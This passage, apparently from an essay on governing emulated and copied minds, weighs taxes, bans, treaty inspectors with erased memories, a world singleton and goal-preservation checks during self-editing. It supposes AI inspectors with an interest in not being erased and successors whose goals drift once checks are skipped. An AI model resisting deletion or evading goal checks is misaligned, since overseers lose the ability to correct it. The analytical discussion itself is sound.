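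A government could charge the same tax on work that its residents buy from merged minds abroad. This would protect separate minds in the home market, but it wouldn't stop the rival from growing. Hanson pointed out that a tax on copies would also take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, if wealth is counted per copy.

### Bans

A ban is simpler than a tax, but it gives up all the extra output, including output from harmless uses. Bostrom thought bans could only supplement other measures. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes when minds are copied, but people also change as they learn, upgrade their abilities or combine modules. To prevent every dangerous change, a government might have to forbid individual experiments and all social reorganisation. Bostrom called such a world "fossilized" and thought it undesirable in itself.

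He adds that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and he sees no ethical way to remove them from the population. This is an objection to trying to prevent such people from existing, but not to forbidding what they want to do. Many people would like to evade taxes, for example, and governments deal with this by checking their accounts.

Hanson also argued that delay could make the eventual change more violent. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as many copies on the first day after a ten-year ban. That would increase the earliest emulations' head start. A government could avoid some of this by lifting the ban gradually, and it could use the ten years to distribute shares. Without such preparation, Hanson's warning is sound.

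Narrow bans look more promising. For example, a rule against irreversible merging without a trial period would reduce output only slightly and would prevent a specific harm. Bostrom accepts such restrictions where they sacrifice little and are ethically acceptable.

### Inspectors who forget what they see

Countries could agree to enforce the same tax or ban, but each would need to know that the others were complying. If 100 human inspectors each checked two data centres a month in a country that has 10,000, they would reach any given site about once every four years. An economy that doubles every month would double about 50 times between visits, so a hidden project could win long before inspectors arrived.

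Shulman's solution is for each country to contribute copies of minds it trusts, which work as inspectors in joint teams. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members can check the information coming in from the site. Each member can independently alert the world to a violation. Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them.

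Operators also regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state. The inspectors first report whether a site breaks the treaty, then lose their memories of everything else they saw there. A country can therefore admit them without much fear that a rival will use their knowledge in an attack. Companies that fear losing trade secrets should also object less to inspectors who can forget them.

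The proposed treaty to restrict copying would itself rely on enormous numbers of copies who accept having their memories erased or being deleted. A society that regards deletion as killing would have to allow it for its own inspectors or let someone else do the policing. The inspectors might also become the most united group in a world of separate people. Mixing lineages gives some protection, since North's inspectors can report South's, but the two groups could come to sympathise with each other more than with the public they serve. Frequent resets would limit that, but would make the treaty rely even more on copying.

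Artificial inspectors might avoid the irony. Forethought describes treaties that AI systems could enforce indefinitely, provided both countries can verify that all their military and police systems will obey them. Nobody yet understands what an AI's weights make it do nearly well enough to verify this. The AI inspectors might also be minds with an interest in not being erased.

### A single authority for the world

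Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control selection permanently. With no outside competitors, it could tax merged minds or subsidise leisure without falling behind. Shulman thought that treaties with copied inspectors could grow into a singleton as more groups joined.

A singleton can take forms other than a world government. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. A singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules. He thought that better surveillance or lie detection could help create one, and that a series of disasters might persuade countries to try.

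He also considered what would happen if nobody deliberately created a singleton. Minds of different kinds might fight over resources, and some might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance by letting others scan and fix their motives. People who value leisure could bargain for a place on the winning side, with a guarantee that it could never betray them. The victors would then form a singleton anyway, after an expensive and dangerous war. Less efficient minds don't always lose in this scenario, but it assumes that they still have something to offer when the bargaining starts.

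The greatest danger of a singleton is that it could become a tyranny that nobody can end. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also argued that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophes could make something worse more likely.

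The main totalitarian regimes of the past didn't last very long, as Caplan noted on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to loosen its controls after Mao's death. Copying could remove the relief that comes when a dictator dies. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploads himself in the 1950s and puts copies of himself in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the police and army. He would never die, and he would have no disloyal subordinates. Editing minds could make matters worse, because a ruler who designed his subjects to love him would hardly need to watch them.

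Even a decent singleton might change too little. Bostrom said it could permit experiments, since it would keep the power to step in later. Forethought argues that a world government would still lose an important source of pressure to improve, because it would have no rivals. Its leaders might also extend their power in stages, using 10 secure years to secure another 20, and then another 40. An authority with a narrow task and a fixed end date would be safer, but its members would have to be willing to let it end.

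Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how likely competition is to destroy what people value. If tyranny and unrestrained competition would be equally bad, building a singleton makes sense only if it is less likely to produce tyranny than to prevent unrestrained competition. If permanent tyranny would be twice as bad, the chance of producing it has to be less than half the chance of preventing unrestrained competition. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and Bostrom kept the question of what to promote now separate from his conclusion that only a singleton could control selection.

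### Competing now and enjoying the gains later

A more hopeful view is that people can keep their values and still compete, provided they are patient. They would adopt whatever strategy wins, gather resources, and spend them on what they care about once the competition is over. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption", because people with good aims can copy the strategies of people with bad ones. He also discussed many ways it could fail.

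Space settlement is the clearest example. Shulman's 2010 paper repeats Hanson's warning that settlers might burn almost everything they reach to travel faster. But suppose one civilisation sends out self-copying probes that only spread, and another sends the same probes with an extra instruction to build happy lives at the end. If the instruction slows the second group by one part in a trillion, it is a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are already out of reach, so settlement would end before the delay mattered, and the second group would hold nearly half of what the two settle.

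The argument holds only if the race ends and the winners can keep what they have won. Forethought thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. If attack is easier, patient people have to keep spending on weapons and may never get to enjoy anything. A firm on Earth faces the same problem if its competitors never stop growing.

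Two civilisations that both want happy lives have a reason to agree on a slower pace, since each would prefer not to waste resources on a race. The same is true if one wants happy lives and the other wants paperclips. A rival that wants growth for its own sake gains nothing from such an agreement. A patient civilisation may still keep up with it, but if burning a whole galaxy makes a fleet slightly faster, only the rival will do so gladly.

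### When winning requires merging or editing

Patience is harder when people object to the winning strategy itself. A civilisation can put off building concert halls without losing its love of music, but someone who refuses to merge because she thinks it would kill her can't merge first and refuse later.

Emulations could get around this by archiving themselves before merging. Ten people, for example, could save their present states and let copies of themselves merge, on the understanding that the merged mind will restart the originals once it has won. Storage takes few resources, so the archive would hardly slow the merged mind down. This would satisfy people who care that separate minds like theirs exist in the end, but not those who think it is wrong to create a copy in order to merge it. The copies would also have to agree to the plan.

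The merged mind would also have to keep its promise to restart the originals. Suppose it edits itself 100 times during the race, and each edit has a 1 per cent chance of removing its wish to do so. The chance that the wish survives is about 37 per cent. If checks by an unedited overseer cut the risk to 0.01 per cent per edit, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forethought suggests a similar safeguard for AI, in which operators reload the original version to judge whether its successors have kept their goals.

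A rival that doesn't care what it becomes can skip these checks. If they use up 1 per cent of a lineage's growth in an economy that doubles every four weeks, the rival would be 1.6 times as large as that lineage after five years and about 90 times as large after 50. A patient lineage can therefore preserve people's values through a short race, even one that requires merging or editing. In a long race, lineages that remember the archive would lose ground to those that have stopped checking, and the people stored in the archive could not object.
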